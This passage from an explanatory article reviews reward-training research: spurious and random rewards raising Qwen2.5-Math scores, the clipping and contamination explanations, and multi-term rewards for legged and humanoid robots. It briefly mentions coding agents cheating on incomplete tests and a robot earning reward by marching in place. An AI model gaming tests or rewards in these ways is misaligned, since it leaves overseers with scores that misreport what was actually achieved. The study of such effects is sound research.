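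An exact rule removes the evaluator's errors about the final answer, although coding agents can still cheat on incomplete tests. A rise in a model's score doesn't show that it learned from the rule. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model, with several rewards that contained little or no correct information. The model was tested on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, and solved 49.4% of them before training.

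| Reward | What earned a point | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a majority answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The random reward serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. Training with correct answers produced a gain of 29.1 points (first row), and training with coin flips produced 21.4, so the correct answers added 7.7 points.

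A change of habit explains part of the gain. Before training, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Together these figures give its starting score:

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4

Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. If answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, a 90% share would have raised the score to 57.6%, and a 100% share to 60.9%. The model trained on random rewards reached 70.8%, so accuracy must also have improved in at least one of the two groups.

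Random rewards can favour one habit over another. Shao and colleagues later traced this bias to the limit that GRPO places on each update. Suppose the limit removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved 20% from its old value. A token with a probability of 0.05 can rise to 0.06 or fall to 0.04 before the limit applies. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which is impossible to reach. The limit therefore restrains only downward pushes on common tokens, so random rewards tend to make common choices more common, which helps if the model's most common method is also a good one.

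Other researchers offer different explanations for the results:

- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that limited updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's choices are. Its training problems don't appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math.
- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames unreliable results on test problems that leaked into the model's original training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorised answers.
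- Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that many reported gains start from baselines that are too low, and that reward training should at least beat a better prompt, which costs nothing.

These explanations can all be partly right. Shao and colleagues found that an irrelevant prompt could sometimes give the untrained model a high score. Their results also fit the idea of leaked answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, training with correct rewards raised the score by 15.3 points, while random and wrong rewards each raised it by 10.2. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

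The effect also depends heavily on the model. The uninformative rewards barely improved two other model families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, and sometimes made them worse. The OLMo models improved substantially only when they were rewarded for correct answers. The study therefore doesn't show that rewards for correct answers are useless. To find out whether a reward taught a skill, a developer needs to compare it with a random reward, test the trained model on new problems, and repeat the experiment with an unrelated model.

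### Robots that learned to walk

Legged robots are among the clearest successes of training by reward, even though their rewards break the rule that a designer should reward outcomes and not methods. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with a reward of 14 terms. The ten with the largest weights are:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| The feet step in the right rhythm | 10 |
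| Speed over the ground matches the command | 5 |
| Turning speed matches the command | 5 |
| Each foot spends enough time in the air | 5 |
| The feet lift to about 8 cm | 5 |
| The body tilts | −5 |
| The body rolls or pitches | −2 |
| Commands to the joints change abruptly | −1.5 |
| A foot slips | −1 |
| Some feet spend longer in the air than others | −1 |

The other four penalise force on the feet and effort in the joints. Their weights are tiny, partly because they multiply large numbers. For example, a force of 100 newtons on one foot becomes 10,000 when squared, and a weight of −0.00002 reduces this to a penalty of 0.2.

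A high total on these terms doesn't guarantee that the robot goes anywhere. The term for speed is 5 × e^(−error), where the error is the difference between the commanded and actual speeds. If the command is 1 metre per second, a robot that marches on the spot still scores 5 × 0.37 = 1.84 out of 5 for speed, and it can score all 10 points for rhythm. The developers therefore also ran the policy on a real robot, compared its speed with the command, and pushed it to see how it responded.

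*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) suggests that many such terms are unnecessary. It reports that rewards for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, and replaces them with a small set that mainly rewards matching the commanded speed. This reward produced stable walking on rough ground and under pushes, for two different robots and with three learning algorithms. That is evidence that the reward was not overfitted in the way Booth and colleagues describe, because a reward tuned to one algorithm would probably have failed with the others.

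*World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) gives the clearest count of real-world successes. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot learned in simulation to cross ground where it has to place its feet precisely. Training combined rewards with a learned model that helps the robot anticipate what comes next. Without further tuning, and using only its own depth camera and body sensors, the real robot succeeded in all ten trials on stepping stones and in nine of ten each on stairs, gaps and balance beams.

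Crossing a beam is a good test because a robot can't do it by exploiting the simulator, and anyone watching can tell whether it fell. Since 37 of 40 trials succeeded, the true success rate on this course could plausibly be from 80% to 97%. The developers tried only one type of robot and did not test it outdoors or on stones of different heights.

### The evidence compared

| Study | Source of the reward | Independent check | Result | Remaining doubt |
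|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues | 30 people with relevant training, by trial and error | Time without hunger under the best policy for each reward | 14 of 30 rewards worked in every layout | One small grid world |
| Knox and colleagues | Authors of nine driving papers | Whether a parked car beats a crashed one | Two of nine passed, but both accepted far too much risk | Tests the rewards, not the trained cars |
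| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4, with selection by a task score | Twenty people's preferences, for one task | Equal to or better than human rewards on 24 of 29 tasks | On the other tasks, the score that chose the reward also judged it |
| Shao and colleagues | A rule that checks answers | Random and wrong rewards, newer problems and other models | 29.1 points gained with correct rewards, 21.4 with random ones | How much of the gain came from memorised answers or a poor starting prompt |
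| *Isaac Sim-to-Real* | 14 terms with hand-set weights | Speed and response to pushes on a real robot | A policy from simulation controlled a real four-legged robot | Which of the 14 terms it needed |
| *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* | A few terms, mainly for matching the commanded speed | Two robots and three learning algorithms | Stable walking on rough ground | Whether so few terms are enough for harder tasks |
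| *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* | Weighted locomotion terms in simulation | 40 crossings by a real robot | 37 succeeded | One type of robot and no outdoor tests |
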